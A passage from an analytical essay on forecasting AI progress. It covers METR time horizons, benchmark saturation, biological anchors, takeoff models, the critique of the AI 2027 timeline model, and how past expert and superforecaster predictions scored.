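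The choice of tasks affects the measured trend. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Over a year, that revision raises the implied growth in time horizons from tenfold to seventeenfold.

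To get a date for a larger event, a forecaster also needs a threshold. Suppose AI could replace a research engineer once its horizon reached a working year of 2,000 hours. Getting there from 27 hours takes 6.2 more doublings, which puts the date in autumn 2028 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and in mid-2030 if it doubles every seven months. But the 2,000-hour threshold is a guess, and a forecaster can't derive it from METR's measurements. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, and says its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs.

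Data from real work suggest that this gap is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its coding agents finished research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these numbers, using each range's midpoint as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October.

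That is about a twelfth of METR's figure, although it was still doubling about every five months. A forecaster who thinks the threshold should apply to real work would therefore add about a year and a half to the date. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is also widening, especially at 80% success. The same rough fit is consistent with this, with the 80% horizon rising only from about 13 minutes to 16, but a curve drawn through two points is weak evidence for a success level far outside them.

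### Why benchmark scores don't rise in a straight line

Most benchmarks give a score between 0% and 100%, so a straight line through the latest scores can mislead forecasters even when AI improves at a steady rate. Suppose a model's underlying ability improves by the same amount every six months, and the benchmark turns ability into a score along an S-shaped curve. Seven tests taken six months apart might then give scores of 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. A line through the first two scores predicts 33% on the fifth test, far below the real score of 73%, while a line through the middle three predicts an impossible 119% on the seventh.

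The true shape is also unknown, because nobody has a unit of ability to compare the scores with. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI works like a thermometer, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Going from 50% to 60% on a test may take more or less progress than going from 80% to 90%, depending on which questions its authors happened to include. The time horizon has a natural unit, but the same objection partly applies. Doubling from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller advance than doubling from one month to two.

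A benchmark saturates when the best models get nearly everything right, so its scores no longer show the difference between a good model and a much better one. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The scores then flatten on a chart, which is easy to mistake for a slowdown in AI.

When a set of test tasks is saturated, estimates of a model's time horizon have a wide margin of error. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide because too few tasks were long enough for the model to fail. Its two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, which is about 13 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

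Harder tasks fix the problem for a while, but they cost more and more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people time themselves on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that new tests can take over as old ones saturate. A combined index still reflects the kinds of test that go into it. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models on them directly. Extrapolating those trends to work such as choosing a research direction requires assuming that they also hold there. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,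 and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford it, rather than extrapolating test scores.

Cotra based the first number on biology. A human brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second, and a person needs about 10^9 seconds, or 30 years, to become a skilled adult. Multiplying these gives 10^24 operations, the lowest of Cotra's anchors. The highest, about 10^41, was all the computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra gave both little weight and relied mostly on estimates in between, for training a neural network about as large as the brain.

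Cotra then assumed three trends that would make the computation affordable. The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of American GDP.

As a simplified example with round numbers, suppose $1 billion buys 10^27 operations in 2025, after allowing for better algorithms. The two halvings each add 0.4 doublings a year and spending adds 0.5, so affordable computation doubles 1.3 times a year. After about 16 years, spending reaches its ceiling and the rate drops to 0.8 doublings a year.

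| Operations needed | Year they become affordable |
|---|---|
| 10^30 | 2032 |
| 10^33 | 2040 |
| 10^36 | 2052 |

Each extra factor of ten delays the date by about two and a half years while spending is growing, and by about four years once it stops. All three rows are well inside Cotra's range, so the biology alone makes the date uncertain by decades.

The date also depends on the trends a model assumes. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that better algorithms had halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, far faster than Cotra assumed. Using that rate in the simplified version moves the date in the middle row from 2040 to 2033.

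Cotra's own median forecast was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the other advances, and partly because she gave more weight to ways of training it that needed less computing power. Her method stayed the same, so the ten-year change shows how much the date depended on the inputs.

### When AI speeds up its own research

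Cotra sets the speed of her trends in advance, while Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), also written for Open Philanthropy, lets AI change it. In Davidson's model, more computation and better algorithms allow AI to do a larger share of tasks, including tasks in chip design and AI research. Chips and algorithms then improve faster, which allows AI to do even more tasks. Investors also spend more as AI becomes more useful.

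Davidson estimated about an even chance that AI would take less than three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. The early part of that period is slow because people still have to do the remaining tasks. If AI did half the work in a research project instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, the project would go only twice as fast.

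Once AI does all of the research, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. If the number of computers is fixed and AI researchers become more productive in step with software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That is 29% less time when r is 2 and 35% more when r is 0.7. Progress speeds up only if r is above 1, and forecasters still disagree about whether it is.

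If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 20 months. Real software must hit some limit before then, so anyone using the formula has to add a limit based on their own judgment.

### GATE and the economy

Epoch AI's *GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of capability model with a model of the economy. Integrated assessment models are best known from climate research, where they link emissions, warming and economic output.

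In GATE, computation and research determine what share of tasks AI can do, which affects how much the economy produces. People in the model then decide how much output to consume and how much to invest, for example in chips or AI research, and the investment determines the next year's computation. Cotra assumed a path for spending, whereas GATE calculates one from the value of automation.

Acemoglu fixed the share of the economy that AI can affect at 20% for a decade, while in GATE the share grows, and that growth funds further growth. GATE also treats tasks as complements, so the tasks AI can't yet do limit the value of the tasks it can. Economists already have the background to debate that assumption.

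They have less to say about another input, the amount of computation AI needs to do a given share of tasks. GATE assumes this amount, much as Cotra and Davidson did, and the assumption largely determines when automation happens in the model. Joining two models therefore carries the technical uncertainty into the estimates of growth and wages, where readers may not notice it.

### What an outside reviewer found in the *AI 2027* model

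An outsider reviewed the timeline model behind *AI 2027* line by line, which is rare for a forecasting model. The AI Futures Project published the model in April 2025 to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does the programming work of an AI company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply. The model used two methods. One extended the trend in METR's time horizon. The other estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and added time for the differences between that benchmark and real work.

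*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025) criticized both methods in detail. titotal, a computational physicist, claimed no expertise in AI, but the model was only about 300 lines of code, and checking it required skill in modeling rather than AI expertise. Eli Lifland, one of the modelers, reviewed the critique for errors before it was published.

The most serious fault was in the time horizon method. In many of its simulated futures, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, n doublings take

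d × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

The doubling times add up to no more than ten times the first one, so the horizon becomes infinite after that long. As titotal pointed out, the model's date then hardly depends on how good AI is today.

Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. AI would get there in 28 months from a horizon of 15 minutes and in 45 months from one of 15 nanoseconds. Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the result by less than a year and a half, which can't be right. The choice of 10% determined the date, and the team had no measurement to support it.

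titotal also found that the written description of the second method did not match the code. The description included a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation ignored the fit and used the team's own estimate of when scores would reach the top. A third problem appeared when titotal ran the model backwards. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up research, and with that assumption its past horizons did not match the ones METR had measured.

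The team accepted some of titotal's criticisms and corrected the account of the RE-Bench step. Lifland released an updated model on June 8, while titotal was still finishing the critique. According to titotal, the update addressed some of the objections, but most still applied.

The team still expected the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. It argued that an AI able to do a one-year project needs few new skills to do a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier. It also defended publishing the least bad model available, because people can criticize reasoning only if they can see it. Both replies are reasonable, but the first supports faster growth in general, not the specific figure of 10%.

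Other readers disagreed in similar ways. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the substance of the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* defends using such models, though its author had earlier tried the code and set the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to nearly zero because it looked suspicious. The author missed several of the other faults, which suggests that a quick look by a capable outsider can't replace a critique like titotal's.

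The review had less effect on the dates. The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030, because he had already added time for mistakes he might not know about. In December 2025 the team replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which put the full automation of coding roughly three years later, mainly because the team now expected partly automated research to speed up progress less. This change in expectation is close to titotal's third objection, but the team rebuilt so much of the model at once that nobody can say how much of the delay was due to the critique.

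The fault in the growth curve was harder to remove. One of the new model's 33 inputs still set whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), that input alone could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The note proposes an eight-input model instead, partly because simpler models are easier to understand and less likely to fit noise in the data.

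### The AI Futures Project's latest dates

The AI Futures Project once called METR's time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports. In August 2026 the project stopped relying mainly on that measure and listed "huge weaknesses" in the method. Among them were that people disagree strongly about faster-than-exponential growth and that no one knows which time horizon would amount to full automation of coding. titotal had raised the first point fourteen months earlier.

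The new main input is coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The team assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and so the forecast date is May 2028.

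The starting value is also uncertain. Kokotajlo's lower bound for it was 1.04, from a METR experiment. Starting from 1.04, with everything else the same, takes 8.9 doublings and gives a date of spring 2030. A range of two years is much smaller than the two decades the old growth input allowed, so the change of method was an improvement.

The team also tried the time horizon and AI company revenue as inputs, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen each method's inputs. The team concedes that it may have leaned unconsciously toward its existing views, and Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

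In April, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The dates jumped again in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, which is about 2^0.8. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

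Every member of the team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The table gives the dates from their separate methods.

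| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Skill at choosing experiments, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speedup per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
| Share of tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
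| Speedup reported by staff, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

These dates agree closely, but several of the methods start from METR's estimate and others start from Anthropic's own data, so an error in either would move several dates together. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the low end of that range means a speedup from AI of only about 1.2 times. This is the same as the team's figure for May, so there would have been little or no growth since then to extrapolate.

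Outsiders can't check the estimate the way titotal checked 300 lines of code. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence, which had several plausible readings.

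## Have forecasts expected too much progress or too little?

Several methods can agree on a date and all be wrong, so forecasts should be judged by what happens. The most famous predictions about AI, from the 1950s and 1960s, greatly overestimated progress. Most scored forecasts of AI's capabilities since 2021 have underestimated it. Forecasts that AI would not yet change economic growth or employment much have been right so far.

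### The first predictions of human-level AI

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced quotations of past AI forecasts to their sources and found that people often exaggerate them. Simon, for example, expected humans to keep some jobs, such as rough manual work and face-to-face services, because machines would have the smallest advantage there. This makes his forecast about employment more moderate, but not his forecast about capability, because he still thought machines would be technically able to do those jobs by 1980.

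Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed a bolder prediction to him, that a machine would match an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, so it is poor evidence of what Minsky thought. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

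The pioneers' views soon stopped being typical of their field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Nearly three in five therefore expected it by 2022, which was too early. The rest may prove to have been right or to have expected too little progress.

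Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. A second boom in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow commercial problems. Few researchers at the time expected human-level AI soon. The history therefore contains one clear period of overoptimism about human-level AI, which is weak evidence for the common view that AI researchers are always too optimistic.

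### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 timelines

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to test the whole record of forecasts. It starts from a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which included a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year by which the stated probability reached 50%, or the median expert's estimate when the prediction came from a group.

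The predictions often differed by fifty years. The most common one was that AI was about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labeled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, and so did 13 of the 33 (39%) they labeled as non-expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and those showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI. They argued that this should be expected because people learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts human-level AI doesn't find out quickly.

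Another popular theory is that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. A test of this theory found little support for it, as only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than, say, a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

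Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the predictor's actual field, and the groups looked different.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages come from small samples, but the pattern is plausible because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose a career working on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guessed that this selection effect moves the median prediction earlier by around two decades, and that the tendency to publish early dates moves it by less than one decade. This is a reason to ask a broader group of people, though their forecasts may not be more accurate.

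The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody had built AGI by 2012, so the only predictions that could have failed by then were those that expected it too soon. A prediction of AGI in 2150 might be a century too late, but nobody can show that until AGI arrives. Until then, any count of failed AGI predictions will include only overoptimistic ones, however good or bad the forecasters are.

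A forecast that failed once could still come true when made again later. In 1960, a forecast that general AI was 15 to 25 years away would have been wrong by 1985. The same forecast made in 2012 meant 2027 to 2037, a period that includes Metaculus's current median for general AI.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. According to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%. Radiologists are in short supply, and their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025.

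Hinton predicted that AI would read scans better than people, a forecast about capability, and inferred that radiologists would no longer be needed, a forecast about effects. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he says he was "way early" on the capability forecast, although regulators have now approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans and radiologists use them a lot.

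The forecast of AI's effect on radiologists failed for reasons that have little to do with how good AI is. Hinton says he based his idea of the job on one former student who only read scans and never spoke to patients. Most radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. American public health insurance pays only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

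He also overlooked how demand would respond. Suppose AI cuts the time a radiologist needs for each scan by 20%, and cheaper scans lead doctors to order 25% more of them. The total work stays the same, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. American radiology caseloads did grow by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. A health economist or a hospital manager could have pointed out these oversights in 2016. This is the best case so far for showing a technologist's forecast to people from other fields. They would have corrected what he said about jobs, but would have had much less to say about how soon AI would read scans well.

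### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2025

The modern record is easier to judge because forecasters answered precise questions with deadlines. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to forecast benchmark scores. As Sarma and colleagues recount, AI experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the actual score was near the top of the range they had thought possible. By the second year, the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress. Steinhardt's forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

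Forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) showed the same bias. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that later happened.

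| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these give the superforecasters an average Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts about 0.58 (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. But language models improved faster than people expected, which affected all four outcomes, so they are not independent evidence.

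The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

The same forecasters expected too much progress in climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. These forecasters were not cautious about technology in general, so a reviewer who moved all their dates in one direction would have made some of them less accurate.

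### A group that expected AGI soon

Both of those contests included people who doubted that AI would advance quickly. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed a very different group of 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and X posts. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. They made their forecasts for the end of 2025 between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. The table uses the results that Epoch AI published with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

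| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | too fast |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | too slow |
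| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | too slow |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too slow |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | too fast |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with errors in both directions. Respondents overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified partly because they reasoned that companies compete on it and that scores rise quickly once they start to climb. Both premises were true, but the score reached only about 81%.

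Some of the accuracy was luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward. The nearly perfect 40% forecast combines the two groups. The announcement moved the forecasts more than most expert reviews are likely to.

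The Cybench error was partly the organizers' fault. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey gave the best score as 35% when a US government institute had already measured 45%. The survey's revenue figure was also out of date, since the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

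Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of the ranges contained it, which is close to the 80% expected with good calibration. For revenue, only 58% did.

The forecasters were less accurate about risk. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own and 30% for chemical and biological weapons. According to Epoch AI, all three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The weapons result is arguable, because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025 and Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave that question unresolved.

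### Todd's scoring of the last 18 months

The broadest recent comparison is Todd's from October 2026, which covers forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself. Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in August 2025 and forecast there that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. He expected more progress than most panelists did. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

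Forecasts were also too low for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% a year before that deadline. Even for 2030, only the top quarter of superforecasters had expected 60% or more on the hard problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

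Most forecasters also expected the longest task that AI completes 80% of the time to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion in July.

Mathematics produced the largest miss. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026, and by October it had announced solutions to hundreds of other open problems. The 2054 date was odd from the start, because the same survey put HLMI in 2042. (The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, since people had not solved these problems either, and a machine could beat people at everything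 and still fail at them.)

LEAP's experts did better on this. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That forecast was in the right direction, although few of the experts who shared it can have expected an announcement within a year.

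Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed low benchmark scores would rise in a straight line, so he underestimated the importance of a rise from 2% to 4%.

Todd scored himself, but he doesn't seem to have been lenient. He calls his estimate of a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous problem by the end of 2027 "woefully off" because it was too low. He also reports that a median forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 looks too high. A bigger problem than self-scoring is that he scored some forecasts before their deadlines, which favors one conclusion.

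Suppose forecasters expect 100 milestones to be reached in 2028. Half are reached two years early and half two years late, so the forecasts are right on average. But at the end of 2026, 50 milestones have been reached early and the other 50 have not been reached, so every forecast that can be scored looks too slow. This is the reverse of the problem with failed AGI predictions, where only forecasts that are too fast can be shown to be wrong.

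Early scoring can't explain all of Todd's result, because the FrontierMath score was already almost three times his forecast with three months to go. LEAP's panelists also had forecasts due at the end of 2025. Most expected AI to be assisting with 4% of work tasks by then, and the real figure was 5.7%, so their forecast was also too low, but by much less. The XPT and AI Digest forecasts had fixed deadlines too. Together, these forecasts suggest that typical experts and superforecasters have clearly expected too little progress in capabilities, while people who follow AI closely and expect AGI soon have been about right.

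Forecasts of physical skills don't fit this pattern. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists tasks from an earlier AI Impacts survey that AI had not managed by the expected date. Researchers had expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021 and to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020.

### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

Leaders of AI companies have mostly predicted progress too early, but by less than their reputation suggests. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18. If the same ratio held over longer periods, Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years would become two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035. There is no evidence yet that it does, and it may not, because unforeseen obstacles have more time to appear over several years than over six months.

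AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a much worse record for forecasters. It tracks 11 of the "loudest" public predictions, and only one of the five that had settled by September 2026 had come true. The four that failed were Hinton's about radiologists, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one that came true was that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

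The ledger makes AI forecasts look wildly optimistic, while Todd gives the opposite impression, partly because the two cover different forecasts. Extreme predictions get more publicity, and few journalists repeat a panel's median estimate of a benchmark score. The ledger also grades each prediction as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true a few months late counts the same as one that is wrong by decades.

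Skeptics' predictions get less scrutiny, often because they have no date. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the coming progress in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Marcus wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* in March 2026 that projections of imminent AGI had been "widely off the mark". He was right about Musk's, but most such projections name a year that has not come yet. Marcus also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks these forecasters go wrong by treating politics as predictable. That criticism is about how governments and people respond to AI, which benchmark results don't measure.

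The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, is unusual because it contains many detailed predictions with dates. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described, according to Todd. At that pace, an event predicted for April 2027, 24 months after publication, would happen after 27 to 34 months, between mid-2027 and early 2028. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

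*AI 2027* described the single course of events its writers thought most likely, in which developments came earlier than their median dates. Such a scenario will often predict events somewhat too early even if its writers are well calibrated, because events can be late by much more than they can be early. Being 10% to 30% too fast is a small error compared with Todd's forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, where it reached 94%.

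### Growth, jobs and revenue

Forecasts of AI's effects have a different record. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in growth or employment by now, and there has been none. Hanania writes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that the people who predicted rapid improvement in AI "have clearly been correct", and that this makes the missing growth and job losses more puzzling.

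Slow deployment could explain this, and radiology shows some of the reasons deployment takes time. But the success of these forecasts is weak evidence about the future, because predicting little change over a year or two is usually safe, as the XPT's simple rules showed. An economist who thinks AI will never add much to growth and a technologist who expects explosive economic growth in 2030 could both have predicted ordinary growth in 2026. It is also too early to judge Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

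Revenue is the clearest exception, because it measures what customers will pay for and it grew faster than even bullish forecasters expected. Companies can spend heavily on AI long before its effects show up in national output. In the AI Digest survey, respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, and some of the highest forecasts of concern assumed that AI would already be disrupting the job market. To correct these errors, a review panel would have had to raise the revenue forecasts and lower the forecasts of concern.

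### What short-range scores say about AGI dates

So far, forecasters' short-range accuracy has had little relation to their long-range views, so it gives little reason to trust one AGI date over another. In the XPT, a person's short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimate of long-term risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people who expected it later, but the difference was well within chance.

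Forecasters who agree about benchmark results can still disagree about what those results mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about whether high scores bring AI close to doing real jobs, so another high score wouldn't settle their disagreement.

How much a result should change an AGI date depends on how differently the two sides expected it to turn out. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, and then AI passes a hard test. If passing was 80% likely in a world where AGI is coming by 2030 and 60% likely in a world where it isn't, the new chance is

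0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 36%

If passing was only 20% likely in the second world, the new chance is 63%. The results in mathematics are probably closer to this case than most benchmark scores are, because many people who expected AGI late also expected AI to lack original ideas for decades. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

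Outsiders can also score the inputs of a timeline before its date arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* does this for Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model. Cotra was right that growing computing power would drive progress, and most critics of her assumptions were wrong. But her median date for AGI, about 2050, now looks roughly twenty years too late, though nobody can score the date yet because AGI has not arrived.

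One XPT question comes close to a direct test. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022, the experts put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

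## Does discussion among experts make forecasts more accurate?

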